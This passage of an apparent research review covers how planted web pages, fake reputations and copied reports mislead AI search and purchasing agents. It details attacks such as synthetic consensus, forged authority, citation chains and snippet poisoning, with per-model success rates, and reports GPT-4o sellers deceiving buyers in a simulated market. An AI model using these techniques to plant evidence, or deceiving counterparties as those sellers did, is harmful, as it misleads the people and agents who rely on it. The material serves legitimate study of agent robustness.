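Nobody can confirm from public data that a particular star is fake, so the researchers checked their method indirectly. It flagged 81% of the projects in a malware campaign that others had already documented. By January 2025, 90% of the flagged projects had disappeared from GitHub, compared with 5% of a random sample. Judging by their names, most of the missing projects offered pirated software, game cheats or cryptocurrency bots, and were probably malware in disguise.

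The stars cost between $0.10 and $2.00 each, but they brought little lasting attention. A 1% increase in fake stars was associated with 0.07% more real stars the following month, about a fifth of the increase associated with real stars. After two months, it was associated with fewer real stars. He and colleagues caution that this is a correlation. Careless maintainers, for example, might both buy stars and neglect their software. Only 78 of the projects reached GitHub's list of trending software. Fake stars seem to work poorly on people who look at the software itself, but a thief needs to fool only a few people who don't.

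### Good behaviour as preparation

One project that He and colleagues examined looked like ordinary machine-learning code for six months before its owner added a link to malware. It had 197 suspected fake stars, and 175 of them were still there more than a year later.

Sellers can do something similar with reputations they have genuinely earned. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (Lei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of eBay by Luís Cabral and Ali Hortaçsu in which negative feedback rose by 44% before sellers left the site. Some of those sellers may have been failing, but a seller about to leave also has little reason to protect a good reputation.

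The best-known case of patient preparation involved XZ Utils, a set of compression tools that almost every Linux system includes. A volunteer named Lasse Collin had maintained it for years. In late 2021, someone using the name Jia Tan began sending useful improvements. During 2022 several other people, including a "Jigar Kumar" and a "Dennis Ens", wrote to the project's mailing list to complain about slow progress and urge Collin to share control. Collin gave Jia Tan more responsibility, and by 2023 Jia Tan was publishing releases.

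The releases of February and March 2024 contained a backdoor that would have let the holder of a secret key run commands on many servers through their remote-login service. Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, found it in late March after noticing that logins were taking about half a second too long. Most stable versions of Linux hadn't yet adopted either release.

Nobody has publicly identified the people behind these names. The claim that the supporters and Jia Tan were working together is an inference from their timing and from how little trace the supporters left elsewhere. If it is right, the attacker combined both methods, inventing supporters to create pressure and doing real work to earn trust. A trust graph would not have helped, because Collin trusted Jia Tan and most of Jia Tan's work deserved that trust. Freund found the backdoor by investigating what the software did, not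 by examining Jia Tan's record.

### When faking costs more than it earns

These cases differ in what the reputation cost and what it could bring in. Suppose a dishonest supplier can gain *B* from everyone it deceives before word gets out, and that faking a good reputation costs *F*. With probability *p* a victim exposes the fraud, and the supplier loses a further amount *K*, such as a deposit or future profits. Faking pays only if

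$$B > F + pK .$$

Let *d* be the fraction of dishonest suppliers for whom faking a good reputation is profitable, and assume that they all fake one while the other dishonest suppliers have none. If a fraction *h* of honest suppliers have an equally good reputation, its likelihood ratio in favor of honesty is *h*/*d*. With *h* at 90% and *d* at 1%, the ratio is 90, which would raise a 20% prior probability of honesty to 96%. If faking is profitable for 30% of dishonest suppliers, the ratio is 3 and the probability rises only to 43%. If it is profitable for all of them, the ratio is 0.9 and the reputation is very slight evidence of dishonesty.

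A score that is good evidence for a small order can therefore be poor evidence for a large one. The clinic also can't judge the risk from its own order alone, because *B* includes every other buyer the supplier might deceive with the same reputation. At the lowest price, a hundred GitHub stars cost $10, which a thief could recover from one stolen cryptocurrency wallet. Jia Tan's reputation took more than two years of skilled work to build, but access to a large share of the world's servers could have been worth far more than that work.

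When the attacker builds a reputation through honest trade, *F* may even be negative, because the trade makes a profit in the meantime. Then only *K*, the loss after exposure, can deter the fraud. Lei and colleagues tested a way to increase it in a simulated market where GPT-4o played both buyers and sellers. A seller could back a claim with a deposit, and a buyer who proved the claim false received the deposit, less a fixed cost for the challenge. Selling a poor product as a good one saves the seller the difference in production costs. The lie stops paying when

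$$pE > C_{\text{good}} - C_{\text{poor}} ,$$

where *E* is the deposit, *C* is the cost of making each product and *p* is the probability of a successful challenge. The sellers exploited the market when only ratings restrained them, and deceived less when deposits were available. But buyers in this market always learned the true quality after purchase. A clinic might use the gloves for years without discovering that the certificate never existed, and with *p* near zero even a large deposit would deter very little.

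### How agents respond to reputations

Microsoft researchers used a simulated market, *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), to test whether agents fall for invented reputations. Customers' agents searched for restaurants or building contractors, exchanged messages with the businesses' agents, and paid. In some runs a business added false credentials to its description, such as a Michelin Guide listing. In others it claimed 50,000 satisfied customers and quoted made-up reviews.

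Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed almost no response to either tactic, and GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash showed little. Two smaller open models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B, paid the dishonest business more often. The first three results are encouraging, though all five models are now at least a year old. The test can't distinguish an agent that recognises false credentials from one that ignores all credentials, because the ordinary descriptions claimed no awards. In a separate experiment in *Magentic Marketplace*, agents accepted the first offer they received between 60% and 100% of the time, which suggests that they may not compare businesses much.

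An agent that resists familiar tricks may still fall for strange ones. In *Whimsical Strategies Break AI Agents*, Huang, Payne and colleagues used 2,500 Wikipedia articles to generate about 30,000 negotiating tactics and tried them on agents selling coffee beans. One buyer cited a fictitious "Geneva Coffee Convention" that capped the price at $2 a bean, half its value to the seller. The agents resisted ordinary appeals to authority, but the odd tactics made GPT-5 sell at a loss in 0.5% of negotiations and Qwen3-4B in 17.1%. Without them, GPT-5 never sold at a loss in 1,000 rounds.

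Models also acquire preferences among real organisations in training. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models by giving them pairs of texts with the same meaning but different source labels and asking which was better. Many of the preferences were sensible. The models chose the *New England Journal of Medicine* 96% of the time for medical papers but only 19% for computer vision papers.

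The researchers then gave the models three real news articles on each of 3,855 events, one left-leaning, one centrist and one right-leaning. Swapping the outlets' names between articles noticeably changed which articles the models picked. Telling the models not to favour any source did little to reduce the preference, and sometimes made it stronger.

The models were worse at recognising who a source was. GPT-4.1-Nano preferred Associated Press Fact Check 80% of the time under its full name, but only 53% under its handle on X. Khan and colleagues warn that attackers could exploit such gaps by creating deceptive identities. Some models also judged a news outlet differently when given its founding year instead of its age.

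*Source Preference in the Wild* (Song, Park and colleagues, 2026) found similar preferences in 12 models that searched the live web for products, hotels and research papers. The study compared pairs of results in which one met one more of the user's requirements than the other. When an agent picked only one of the two, it typically picked the worse result 68% of the time if that result came from a site it preferred and the better one came from a site it avoided. When the sites were reversed, the figure was 2%.

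Training can create such a preference where none existed. Song and colleagues invented pairs of shops and trained three small models on choices in which one shop had the better product 80% of the time. Afterwards, the models chose that shop 70% to 75% of the time even when both products were equally good. They had learned a reputation that was accurate in training, and they kept relying on it when it no longer indicated which product was better.

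These experiments measured which items agents select, and agents may judge factual claims differently. If the same habit carries over, though, the glove supplier doesn't have to build a reputation, because it can post on any site that models already favour and that lets almost anyone publish. Such a site's reputation is weak evidence about whoever wrote a particular page.

Agents relied on the site most when they lacked a fact they needed. Some justified choosing a product with no listed price by reasoning that the shop was usually cheap. When Song and colleagues added the same acceptable price to both products, all five models they tested chose the preferred shop less often, by 3 to 28 percentage points. Telling the models that the shop had no bearing on price made almost no difference.

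## Experiments on people and models given prepared reports

Psychologists, economists and computer scientists have tested whether people and language models take into account that sources may share an origin, or that someone may have bought a reputation. They give the subjects a fixed set of reports and ask for a verdict. Because the subjects can't search for anything else, the experimenters know how many origins the reports have, and can change that number while keeping the rest the same.

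### People and shared sources

In *The Illusion of Consensus* (2019), the psychologists Sami Yousif, Rosie Aboody and Frank Keil gave participants news articles that agreed on a conclusion. The articles relied either on separate primary sources or all on the same one. Participants were about equally confident in the conclusion either way, even right after saying that separate sources make a conclusion more believable.

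Equal confidence could mean that people give repetition too much credit, or that they give separate sources too little. Saoirse Connor Desai, Belinda Xie and Brett Hayes, who investigated this in *Getting to the Source of the Illusion of Consensus* (2022), suspected that participants had been unsure whether the separate sources were independent. When they made the independence clear, people did trust the true consensus more than the false one.

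The economists Benjamin Enke and Florian Zimmermann used a task with a calculable right answer in *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation* (2019). Four computers, A to D, each produce a noisy estimate of an unknown number. The participant sees A's estimate directly, plus three reports that each average A's estimate with one of the others. If A's estimate is 100 and the other three are 20, the participant sees 100, 60, 60 and 60. The naive average of those numbers is 70, but the average of the four original estimates is 40. The naive average gives A's estimate a weight of 5/8 instead of 1/4.

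Many participants made this mistake and others did not, although most had the arithmetic skills to avoid it. The error shrank when the researchers simplified the task or drew attention to the estimates behind the reports.

### What extra copies do to a language model

The judge experiment in *Copies Are Not Confirmations* put four language models in a similar position. Each model read one to ten reports from invented outlets and judged whether a claim was true or false. The most informative claims were 80 lies about invented people, because no model could know anything about those people beforehand. Without a report, no model accepted more than 1% of these lies.

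| Reports shown | Llama 3.2 | phi4 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One report | 6% | 21% | 93% | 64% |
| Three copies | 71% | 90% | 100% | 76% |
| Ten copies | 44% | 50% | 100% | 85% |
| Three different wordings | 34% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Three copies and a one-source note | 74% | 82% | 79% | 0% |
| Three copies and a provenance table | 42% | 88% | 49% | 1% |

The models accepted true claims about invented people at nearly the same rates as false ones, because nothing in the reports distinguished the two. Accepting a lie was therefore not a mistake in itself, and the useful measure is how acceptance changed when the reports did. Two more copies of the same text add almost no evidence, so acceptance should have stayed about the same. But it rose from 21% to 90% for phi4, a mid-sized open model, and from 6% to 71% for the smaller Llama 3.2. Gemini Flash already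 accepted most single reports, so its rate had little room to rise. Gemini Pro's rise was small enough that it could be due to chance.

The effect persisted when phi4 could answer "Unsure" as well as yes or no. It called the lies true 33% of the time after one report and 96% after three copies.

Much of the effect came from the outlets' names. When all three copies carried the same outlet's name, Llama accepted none of the lies and phi4 accepted 62%.

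Ten copies persuaded Llama and phi4 less than three copies did. This resembles the distrust of unanimity that is justified under Gunn and colleagues' model, but the experiment can't establish that the models were suspicious. Some of phi4's answers to long prompts ran past the length limit and were counted as rejections. Excluding those answers, phi4 accepted 61% of the lies after ten copies, still well below 90%. Its acceptance stayed high when a prompt of the same length contained only three copies and seven unrelated reports.

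Identical wording more clearly seemed to reduce acceptance when the three texts appeared under the names of Reuters, the Associated Press and BBC News. Phi4 accepted 55% of the lies and Gemini Pro accepted 50%, less than when the same texts came from unknown outlets. When the three texts under those names were worded differently, both models accepted at least 95% of the lies.

Prior knowledge offered some protection. Gemini Pro accepted lies that contradicted well-known facts 6% of the time with no report, 16% with three copies of a report and 31% with three wordings of it. But it also failed to accept most genuine updates to facts it had learned, with acceptance rates of 6%, 11% and 41% in the same three conditions. The glove supplier's certificate is more like the claims about invented people, since a model's training is unlikely to have covered one small firm's paperwork.

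According to *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, *Whose Facts Win?* by Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) found that models generally prefer institutional sources when two sources disagree, but that repeating the less credible source's claim can reverse this preference.

### One convincing report

A planter can also make the false evidence more convincing instead of planting more of it. Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Facade of Truth*, had GPT-4.1 distort real news articles into 4,800 false claims and then invent evidence for them, such as expert statements and leaked reports. One copy of the model drafted the evidence, another looked for conflicts with well-known facts, and a third rewrote the evidence to remove those conflicts.

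Wan and colleagues asked several models to rate their belief in each claim from 1 to 5. Without evidence, GPT-5 gave the subtlest false claims an average of 1.94. With first drafts of the evidence, the average fell slightly to 1.72. It rose to 3.57 after one round of criticism and rewriting, and to 3.91 after three rounds. They report an average increase of 93% across the models, although percentages are hard to interpret on a scale that starts at 1.

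A single polished piece of evidence produced most of the increase, raising GPT-5's belief scores by 85%, and each further piece added less. Another model, Qwen-turbo, was misled more when its reasoning mode was on. Without evidence, it rated the subtlest claims about 2 out of 5 in either mode, but with polished evidence it rated them 4.05 with reasoning and 3.36 without. The researchers suggest that the model was checking whether the evidence was coherent, not whether it was true.

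The evidence also changed the models' advice. On 800 questions, such as whether to get vaccinated, it altered 29% of GPT-5's recommendations and 38% of Qwen2.5-72B's, often replacing cautious advice with riskier advice.

Every claim in the test was false, which makes the models look more gullible than the results justify. To find out whether the models trusted the fabricated evidence too much, the researchers would have had to see how the models rated true claims with evidence of the same quality. A reader who can't check a detailed report should usually believe its claim somewhat more than a bare assertion, and how much more depends on how often such reports are fabricated. Human domain experts also rated 89.5% of the fabricated evidence as credible.

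### Telling the model that the reports share a source

An obvious remedy for repetition is to tell the model about it. Some versions of the copies experiment included a note that all the reports were reprints of one wire story and counted as one source. A model that applied the note correctly should have treated three copies like a single report.

None of the four models did. Llama and phi4 answered much as before. Gemini Flash accepted 93% of the lies after a single report, 79% with three copies and 20% with ten, although the note gave both sets of copies the same value as a single report. Gemini Pro accepted none of the lies, compared with 64% after a single report, but it also rejected every true claim about an invented person. It seems to have treated the note as a warning about the claim instead of a fact about the number of sources.

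Such caution is a problem because much honest news comes from a single agency. The result looks better when Gemini Pro could answer "Unsure", as it did for every claim with the note. But after a single report it had called 11% of the lies true, so the note still made it more doubtful than having only one source did.

A provenance table listed each report's outlet and the wire story it came from, with no instruction about what to conclude. The table affected Gemini Flash and Llama more than the note did, but had no effect on phi4. Gemini Pro again rejected nearly everything.

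The experimenters also tried misleading notes. Falsely describing copies as independent didn't significantly raise acceptance for any model. But when a note described three differently worded reports as rewrites of one story, Gemini Pro's acceptance fell from 100% to 36%. So the supplier may gain little by declaring its pages independent, but a competitor might be able to discredit honest reports about a product by alleging that they all came from one press release.

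For models that ignore notes, the more dependable course is to remove copies before the model reads them, provided that software can find them.

### When counting each source once is wrong

Counting only a source's first report can discard useful evidence. When a laboratory tests three samples of a glove, for example, each result gives its customer new information. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, built a test with an exact answer for how much a source's later reports should count.

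Two sources each issued three reports on whether a hidden fact was true or false, and each report had a 65% chance of being right. The researchers varied the correlation between the errors of reports from the same source. At a correlation of 1, the three reports always agreed, so the second and third added no evidence. At 0, the reports erred independently and shared only the source's name. The prompt gave the models all of this information, including the numbers.

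One report has a likelihood ratio of 0.65/0.35, or 1.86. Three agreeing reports from one source count as between one and three separate reports, depending on the correlation. The table gives this value and the correct probability for a fact that starts at 50% and has six reports that it is true. The last column gives the change in error for one model, Claude Haiku 5.5, when the researchers told it to count each source once. The error is the average squared distance from the correct probability, so a positive change means worse answers.

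| Correlation within a source | Worth of three agreeing reports | Correct probability | Change in Haiku's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 97.6% | +0.0295 |
| 0.3 | 1.70 | 89.2% | +0.0066 |
| 0.6 | 1.27 | 82.9% | −0.0095 |
| 1 | 1 | 77.5% | −0.0302 |

(Clemen and Winkler's discount for correlated estimates gives 1.88 and 1.36 for the middle rows. It is therefore a reasonable approximation for yes-or-no reports, if slightly generous.)

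Counting each source once gives 77.5% in every row. This is correct in the last row and nearly 20 percentage points too low in the first.

Without the instruction to use only the earliest report from each source, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol came within 0.001 of the correct probability in all but one or two of 2,976 cases. When given the instruction, both models followed it exactly, and their answers got worse whenever the correlation was below 1. When the errors were separate, the models' average squared error rose from nearly zero to 0.044, a typical miss of about 21 percentage points. When each source's reports always agreed, the instruction changed nothing, because both models were already discounting the repeats.

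Haiku, a cheaper model that ran with its reasoning turned off, did overcount. It treated three perfectly correlated reports as worth 2.9 separate ones. Two older open models overcounted more, with Qwen2.5-32B at 3.4 and Gemma 3 27B at 5.5. The instruction helped Haiku when correlation was high but hurt it when correlation was low.

GPT-6 Luna, which also ran without reasoning, had the opposite problem. It most often answered with the starting probability, regardless of the reports. The instruction reduced Luna's error by 0.014 when errors were separate, the condition in which the rule is least accurate. Yet Luna matched the rule's answer in only 165 of these 744 cases, and in 164 of those the answer was the starting probability. A developer who tested only whether models followed the instruction would have ranked Luna last, although it was the only one of the four that the instruction helped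 in these cases.

Shao and colleagues also tried a milder note, in which they told the models that copies add nothing, that other reports from the same source may add something, and that they should avoid both overcounting and undercounting. The note did almost no harm to any of the four models, but when the reports were perfectly correlated, it helped Haiku only about a tenth as much as the blunt rule did.

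*Copies or Sources?* by Gao, Li and colleagues (2026) describes another experiment that found similar harm. According to Shao and colleagues, telling models about the sources could weaken the effect of distinct documents by 0.04 to 0.12 in log-odds, which is only one to three percentage points for a claim at even odds.

Opus and Sol earned their near-perfect scores on a calculation with known inputs. In a follow-up with 998 of the cases, the researchers withheld the exact error rates and described the level of correlation only in words. Opus then matched the full-information answer in 319 cases and Sol in 435, though no model could be expected to match it every time without the numbers. Opus still counted three agreeing reports as 1.86 independent ones, close to the correct figure of 1.70.

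If the clinic's agent suspects planting, counting each source once prevents overconfidence when reports are copied, but makes the agent less accurate when they are honest and separate. The agent can apply this rule only if it knows which reports belong to which source. The prompt in this experiment included that information, but the glove pages would not.

### Recognising a shared origin without acting on it

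Even correct information about where sources originated may not affect the conclusion drawn from them. Krishna, Harit and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough*, using medical research, where one clinical trial often produces several papers. The later papers may add useful detail, but they still report the same trial.

One claim was that the drug erenumab reduces migraines. The researchers first showed GPT-5.5 the main report of a trial called STRIVE, then offered it a later analysis of STRIVE and the report of a different trial, ARISE, and asked which was independent. It chose ARISE in all ten attempts. In separate conversations, they showed it the STRIVE report with the later STRIVE analysis and asked for a combined judgement. In all five attempts, it marked the later analysis as independent corroboration. GPT-5.5 did the same with claims about an asthma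 drug and a kidney treatment.

An instruction to combine the evidence by trial, along with the trials' identifiers, cut this error from four out of five to none in each of two further medical topics. GPT-5.5 still gave credit to trials that were independent. Repeated attempts used identical text, so these findings rest on five topics rather than dozens of separate cases. Smaller models gave mixed results, and two of them picked out the independent trial only half the time, no better than guessing.

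In *What Counts as Evidence?*, Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026) found the same gap across a wider range of models. In their invented scenarios, two sources disagree. One has been right in seven of eight earlier reports and the other in four of eight. Eight of the 13 models could tell which source had the better record at least 98% of the time. The researchers then swapped the records. Because nothing else separated the sources, the swap should have reversed a model's choice almost every time. GPT-6 Sol's choices reversed completely. Claude Opus 4.7's shifted by 33 percentage points, GPT-5.4's shifted by 6, and Qwen3.8-27B's didn't shift at all.

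Some models that neglected a source's record still took shared origins into account. Repeating a report changed Qwen3.5-27B's choices by 2 points, and having a second speaker pass on the same observation changed them by 5.7. When the second speaker had a separate observation, the choices moved a further 58.7 points. This is much closer to sound reasoning than how Llama and phi4 handled copied news. However, the scenarios stated which observation each speaker was passing on, which news reports seldom do.

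The same model's results also varied between tests. A separate origin moved GPT-6 Sol's choices by 42 points in this test, but by less than 1 point in another that also varied the sources' records and the quality of the evidence. A single score for a model's sensitivity to independence would therefore be misleading.

The researchers could change these habits by changing the prompt. For Qwen3.5-27B, restating the relevant facts in plain prose raised the effect of swapping records from 1 point to 26. Arranging the same facts by source made little further difference, but an explicit rule for weighing them raised the effect to 64. A smaller Qwen model hardly responded to the records under any prompt, although the rule made it more sensitive to shared origins. Zhang and colleagues tested these prompts on only three Qwen models, so the prompts may work differently on others.

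In *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, Kawada and Kellis (2026) tested separately whether 12 models could judge a proposed answer and whether they would use it. On problems with logical constraints, models that had correctly rejected an answer still adopted it 93% to 100% of the time when they received it as outside evidence. A model's ability to criticise a page when asked is therefore poor evidence that it will disregard the page when answering a question.

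They also found that models are more easily persuaded of answers they already considered likely. In one of their examples, a calculator gives 137 for 4 × 28 + 15, when the correct answer is 127. A model is more likely to accept this error if it was already inclined to make it. The glove supplier's claim is persuasive for a similar reason, because a buyer would expect an established manufacturer to make it. The same evidence could also improve a weak model's answers and harm a strong model's, since more of the strong model's answers were correct to begin with.

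Opus 5.5 weighed six reports almost perfectly, while GPT-5.5 counted one trial twice. This may reflect differences in the tasks as well as the models. Shao and colleagues supplied the error rates and asked for a probability, whereas Krishna and colleagues supplied medical papers and left the model to realise that it should count trials rather than papers. An agent that finds planted pages must also work out what to count, without even a trial number to show which pages share a source.

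### What changes when the subject can check

All these subjects had to decide using only the material they were given. *Does a Tool Result Carry More Authority Than Plain Text?* (Bronder, 2026) suggests how much that may matter. Claude Opus 5 had to report the colour code assigned to an item, or abstain if it lacked a sufficient basis for an answer. The only record that named the item gave a false code. The model repeated the false code in 57 of 60 trials when the record arrived as a tool's output, and in 60 of 60 when it arrived as ordinary text.

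In a separate run, the model also had a tool that could look up the assignment. It used the tool in all 144 conversations and never adopted a false code in the 96 where it had seen one. Bronder warns against reading this as a measure of the tool's effect, because the two runs also differed in their instructions and dates. The prompt invited the model to check, checking took one call, and the tool's answer was always correct, none of which is guaranteed for an agent on the web.

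Experiments with prepared reports can therefore overstate how vulnerable agents are, since a real agent might check with the certificate issuer and discard the supplier's pages. They can also understate it, because a real agent chooses its own search terms and when to stop, and may never find the evidence that an experimenter would have given it.

Several of the best results came from models that had been told which reports shared a source, or could tell from a trial number. An agent on the web would also have to work this out for itself, and experiments with prepared reports can't show whether it would think to look.

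## Experiments on search agents in a manipulated web

An agent that chooses its own searches may find the evidence that settles a claim, or may stop too early. To see which happens, researchers let agents search freely but use a program between the agent and the search engine to add planted pages to the results. They seldom publish false pages on the real web, where other people would read them. They also ask the same questions with nothing planted, as a baseline.

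### Planted pages among real results

SearchGEO, a test that Chen and colleagues ran on 13 models, is the closest match to the glove supplier's scheme. It has 44 questions about health, finance, law and consumer technology, such as which supplements to take for type 2 diabetes. For each question, the researchers saved real Google results and invented a brand or service for an attacker to promote. Planted pages replaced either the first result or the first three in a list of ten, so the agent always saw at least seven real results. If the agent then searched for something less closely related, it got live results with nothing planted.

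The researchers compared five kinds of manipulation:

- *Hidden text* promotes the brand in parts of a page that a browser doesn't display.
- A *misleading snippet* promotes the brand in the search results, although the page itself never mentions it.
- *Forged authority* is a single page that appears to come from an institution or an expert.
- *Synthetic consensus*, described earlier, uses three unlinked pages of different types.
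- A *citation chain* uses an authoritative page, a review citing it, and a forum post citing both.

An attack counted as successful if the final answer recommended the brand, even with a caveat such as "consult a professional". With nothing planted, none of 572 answers recommended the brand. The table gives success rates for seven of the models.

| Model | All attacks | Forged authority | Synthetic consensus | Citation chain |
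|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 31.4% | 27.3% | 72.7% | 65.9% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 25.8% | 25.0% | 45.5% | 75.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 21.2% | 18.2% | 52.3% | 50.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 20.1% | 22.7% | 34.1% | 61.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12.5% | 18.2% | 27.3% | 29.5% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.8% | 0.0% | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average of all 13 | 13.4% | 14.2% | 24.8% | 37.2% |

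The overall rates are low partly because half the attacks used hidden text or misleading snippets, which rarely worked on any model. Gemini 3 Flash recommended the brand in 31.4% of all attacks, but in nearly three-quarters of the attacks where three pages agreed.

Hidden instructions to promote the brand worked on Gemini 3 Flash 2.3% of the time, while hidden text describing an invented study in the brand's favour worked 18.2% of the time. This difference supports Schlichtkrull's distinction between instructions and content.

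The most resistant models seem to have resisted manipulation in different ways. Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged planted pages as possibly coordinated and based its answers on the other pages. GPT-5.4-mini searched only 1.4 times per question on average, and Chen and colleagues suggest that it relied on knowledge from its training. Such knowledge would not help with a small supplier's certificate. DeepSeek-V4-Pro searched 4.9 times per question, more than any other model, and still recommended the brand in 9.1% of attacks.

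Across all the models, synthetic consensus succeeded in 8% of health cases and 11% of finance cases, but in 42% of legal cases and 39% of consumer technology cases. Answers to health and finance questions may be harder to manipulate because models have often learned a standard answer.

To detect influence short of a recommendation, the researchers also scored how far each answer had moved towards the attacker's aim, from 0 to 1, and subtracted the score of the same model's clean answer. When citation chains produced no recommendation, 15% of answers had still moved by at least 0.3. Including these, citation chains noticeably affected 47% of answers, compared with the 37% that recommended the brand. Some of the movement may be ordinary variation between runs, since hidden text and misleading snippets also produced shifts this large in 2.5% to 2.7% of the cases where they failed.

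### Whether more sources persuade more

Chen and colleagues then varied the number of planted pages shown to Gemini 3 Flash. The success rate was 39% with one source, 55% with two distinct sources in agreement, and 77% with three. Repeating a single institutional page two or three times had little effect on the rate.

Ignoring exact repeats is sensible, but the response to the third distinct source is harder to justify. Under the planting formula, if someone has planted sources for 5% of false claims, a third agreeing source raises the probability that the claim is true by only about one percentage point. Success rates are not probabilities of belief, so the two figures aren't directly comparable, but an agent that allowed for planting would have had little reason to change its answer so often because of one more page.

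Citation chains worked at least as well as synthetic consensus on all ten models from outside the Gemini family, even though chains should be easier to see through, because their links show that the review and the forum post depend on the first page. Chen and colleagues infer that most models need an authority as well as agreement before they recommend an unfamiliar brand. The chain added both an authority and links, so the experiment can't separate their effects, but it does show that visible links did not stop the chains from working.

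Extra planted documents made much less difference in an experiment on longer research tasks. In *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote documents supporting a false conclusion for each of 100 tasks. In one task, the documents described a nonexistent setting in a chemistry program and said that 92% of research groups in the field had adopted it. The experiment tested two open research systems, DeerFlow and WebThinker, each with three models. Without the documents, no report adopted a false conclusion. With one document, an average of 54.7% of reports did, and with two to five documents, the rate stayed between 58% and 61%.

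One possible reason for the difference is that Zhu and colleagues' first document was already close to the most persuasive kind. By default, all their documents looked like research papers from prestigious institutions. When the same claims appeared as social media posts, adoption fell from 61% to 37.5%. SearchGEO's three pages were of different types, so each added a new kind of support. An invented brand also has to compete with well-known rivals, whereas there may be no page that contradicts an invented software feature.

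The commercial Gemini Deep Research responded more like SearchGEO's agents, with adoption rising from 27% with one document to 54% with three. The researchers couldn't alter its web search, so they supplied the documents as local files, which an agent might reasonably trust more than a web page.

### One false page against several true ones

The real pages in SearchGEO couldn't contradict claims about brands that didn't exist. In *Synthetic Web*, Shah and Ozgur (2026) gave agents a better chance to find the truth. They generated four fictional worlds with 15,476 articles on 77 websites and removed questions that GPT-5 could often answer without searching. They then asked every model the remaining 587 questions ten times each. In the manipulated runs, one false article appeared at the top of the agent's first search results.

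In one example, the question is about the maximum penalty under a fictional law. At least four articles give it as $2.5 million. The false article says $8.7 million and dismisses the lower figure as a common mistake.

GPT-5 answered 65.1% of the questions correctly in the clean runs and 18.2% in the manipulated ones. The older o3's accuracy fell from 48.4% to 16.7%. GPT-5 hardly searched or read more in the manipulated runs. It averaged 6.61 tool calls, compared with 6.45 in the clean runs, although it could have made up to 100. In some runs it read several of the true articles and still gave the false answer. The models remained confident in their wrong answers.

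People using the same search tool correctly answered 98% of 50 sampled questions in clean runs and 93% in manipulated ones. The sample came from a single world and is too small for a precise comparison, but the results show that the available articles were enough to find the right answer.

Shah and Ozgur suspect that the models give too much weight to the top result. They never moved the false article lower in the results, so they could not test this, and other experiments give reason to doubt it. Position made no significant difference in SearchGEO, and in Zhu and colleagues' experiment the adoption rate was 66.2% with the documents at the front of the results and 64.5% with them at the back. The false article's content may matter more, since it addresses the exact topic of the question and, in the example, also explains away the true answer.

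An agent that only counted sources would have avoided this mistake, because the true answer had more support. But synthetic consensus would easily fool the same agent, so a good result on only one of these tests doesn't show that an agent judges sources well.

In *SAFESEARCH*, Dong, Guo and colleagues (2026) also planted a single page, but placed it after five real results. They tested 17 models on 300 cases covering advertising, bias, harmful advice, prompt injection and misinformation. Their results suggest that letting an agent investigate further can help. GPT-4.1-mini gave the harmful answer in 90.5% of cases when a program searched once using the user's exact words. The rate fell to 77.8% when the model could make up to three searches of its own, and to 57.4% in a system that divided the question into parts and reviewed its findings. Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate fell from 19.8% with the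 single search to 4.6% with its own searches, the lowest in the study.

The high rates partly reflect how Dong and colleagues chose the cases. They kept a case only if a small model, Qwen3-8B, gave the harmful answer with the planted page and not without it. This filter removed 69% to 93% of the drafts, depending on the type of harm, and made that model's baseline without the planted page zero by construction. The results are therefore better for comparing agents than for estimating how often an ordinary unreliable page would mislead them.

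### When the false page arrives

A page an agent reads early can lose influence as the agent learns more. Zhu and colleagues tested this by changing when the planted documents appeared. The systems adopted the false conclusion in 40.5% of reports when the documents came with the first search and in 44.2% when they came during later searches. They adopted it in 85.5% when the documents came with the last search, just before the system wrote its report.

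WebThinker did better than DeerFlow when the false documents came first (27.7% compared with 53.3%) but slightly worse when they came last (87.7% compared with 83.3%). It splits a task into smaller searches and condenses what it reads, which may discard some false material. Its advantage when the false documents came first seems to have come from having time to find other evidence rather than from recognising that the documents were false.

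An attacker usually can't control when an agent reads a page. But a purchasing agent may well choose a supplier first and look for confirmation of its certificate last, so it would read the planted pages when they could do the most harm.

### Getting a page in front of the agent

An attack on the real web can also fail because the agent never sees the page. Zhang and colleagues measured this risk for three open research systems running GPT-4o-mini, using 176 questions on topics such as restaurants or cancelling a subscription. For each topic, they identified the user-generated page, such as a forum thread or video, that a system retrieved most often. They then simulated adding about 13 words to the page's search snippet to promote something that doesn't exist.

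| System | Altered page returned | Invented name in report, if returned | Invented name in report, overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co-STORM | 60.6% | 50.6% | 30.7% |
| STORM | 76.2% | 48.6% | 37.1% |
| OmniThink | 57.4% | 37.8% | 21.7% |

The last column is the product of the other two, because reports contained an invented name only when the search had returned the altered page. Altering three pages per topic raised the overall rates to between 33% and 46%. When the systems read whole forum threads instead of snippets, the planted text made up at most 4% of what they read, but the overall rates were still 18% to 31%.

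Results varied widely by topic. None of the systems retrieved an altered page on weight-loss supplements. After retrieving an altered page, the systems named an invented roadside-assistance service in 45% to 100% of reports, but an invented cryptocurrency investment in no more than 30%. In a separate test with 460 more varied questions about supplements, the altered text reached the agent 21.5% of the time, and the invented compound appeared in 10% of reports.

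These figures could be too high or too low for a real attack. Zhang and colleagues chose their target pages from the systems' search records, which an outsider would not have, and they assumed that no moderator deleted the text. They also counted any mention of the name, which is a weaker result for the attacker than a recommendation. But they always put the text at the end of the page's content, where a system is most likely to cut it off.

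### True pages that answer a different question

A planted page can be accurate. In *Lazy Grounding*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) took questions from four existing benchmarks, changed a detail in each so that the answer changed too, and planted accurate documents about the altered question. For example, an agent asked for the official winner of Best Picture might find a page about the film that the presenters announced by mistake.

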